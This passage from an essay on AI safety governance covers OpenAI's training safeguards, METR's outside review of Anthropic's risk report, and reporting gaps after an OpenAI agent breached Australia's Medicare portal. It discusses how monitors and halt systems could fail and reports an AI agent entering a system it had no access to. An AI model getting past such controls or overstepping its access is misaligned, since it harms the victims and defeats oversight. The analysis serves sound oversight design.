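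OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, calls the new arrangement defence in depth. It has separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, and that the system automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet anyway. A central system can also halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

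The missing connection and the monitoring overlap, because the monitoring can limit the damage if the first safeguard fails, but they are not fully independent. An engineer who opened a connection by mistake might also leave it off the list that the monitor watches. OpenAI could test for this by occasionally opening a harmless connection without telling the monitoring team. A central halt system has a similar weakness, since a fault in it could leave every job running.

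When OpenAI's monitoring flags a process, a human investigator has a limited time to decide whether it is a false alarm. If the investigator cannot decide in time, the process must shut down, CPO Magazine reports. In the volunteer's dilemma, the harm goes ahead if everybody waits, but under this rule a flagged process continues only if an identifiable person decides to let it.

This stops some useful work. If investigators fail to respond to one alert in ten, an ordinary alarm lets a tenth of the real incidents continue. OpenAI's rule would stop those incidents, along with a tenth of the harmless jobs that set off false alarms. The risk then is that investigators will clear alerts too readily because they are tired of interrupting colleagues' work. A company would need to plant some real problems among the false alarms to find out whether that is happening.

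OpenAI's incident plans also separate finding problems from responding to them. The company expects to hear of problems from automated monitoring, staff, users, regulators and the press, and designated teams then investigate and act. It requires more than one person to approve some kinds of access to the files that contain its unreleased models, a rule that no law in this area spells out.

Much of the argument that training is safe is still informal. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a major training run, but treats full safety cases as a longer-term goal. OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom also lists Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, announced on 9 November 2026. Even with such documentation and tools, someone must still be willing to order a stop to an expensive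 run when the evidence is unclear.

### An outside look at Anthropic's risk report

A second assessor can disagree with an owner even when both use the same company's records. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models. In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report and concluded that Anthropic had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's progress.

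METR, which had seen internal data, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of this speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. This mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

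On 10 November, five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It attributed the decision to its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than to what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic may have been about to reach that conclusion anyway, so the timing alone doesn't show that the outside review prompted it.

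The review is still good evidence for having a second reviewer, since METR found something that readers of the August report would not have known. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but the public has to trust METR's judgement without seeing that evidence. METR could correct Anthropic's account of the risk but could not stop anything, so somebody at Anthropic still had to decide what to do.

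METR is also one of the four organisations OpenAI has brought in, with Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. If METR's methods have a blind spot, it could miss the same problem at both companies. Using four assessors reduces that danger if at least two examine the same question in different ways. If each takes a separate topic, each topic gets only one outside check.

### Three months before Australia heard

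In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was not told until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

A delay like this can have two causes, which need different remedies. If nobody at a developer notices what its agent has done, the developer needs better monitoring, and a named owner would not help. If people notice but each assumes someone else will call the victim, as seems to have happened with Cruise's regulators, the developer needs one person whose job is to make that call.

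Legal deadlines help less than they appear to. Under the code, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, or two days if its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, counted from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. California's 15 days also start at discovery. A company that does not check its agent's records until September can therefore report an earlier breach that month and still be on time. A breach with minor effects may not have to be reported at all.

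European developers send their reports to the AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities, while Californian developers send theirs to the state's emergency services office. A developer could meet both duties without telling the organisation whose computers its agent entered. Under OpenAI's framework of May 2026, the month before the Medicare breach, the company considers whether the law requires a report and whether any other outreach is advisable, so telling a victim is left to the company's judgement.

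A company could instead make warning the victim a duty by giving the task its own row in the responsibility chart. If an agent entered an outside system, one person would have to tell that system's operator within a day or two of the first alert, even if the investigation was unfinished. That person would need permission to send the warning without waiting for the lawyers, because by the time the company agrees on the wording, it may be too late for the victim to close the security hole.

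### What each design leaves open

The table lists who is accountable under each arrangement, which check has a second reviewer, and what a company or lawmaker would still have to assign.

| Design | Who has to answer | What gets a second check | What it leaves unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| European code, Commitment 8 | Executives who run research or products | The owners' management of risk | Risks that fall between two owners |
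| AI Act's two-person rule | The organisation using the system | Each biometric match | Which person answers if both confirm a wrong match |
| California's SB 53 | Whoever the company's framework names | Nothing in particular | Which executive accepts the risk |
| White House accord | The company, with a board committee overseeing | Whether controls work as intended | Whether the controls are enough, and who repairs them first |
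| Singapore's framework | Several groups, each for its part | Whether human approvals still work | The risk as a whole |
| OpenAI's release process | The chief executive or a designated person | The decision, if the board steps in | A veto below board level |
| Anthropic's release process (2025) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The decision to release | Which of the two answers for a joint mistake |
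| Google DeepMind's release process (2025) | A governance body | The safety case | The person who answers for the body's decision |
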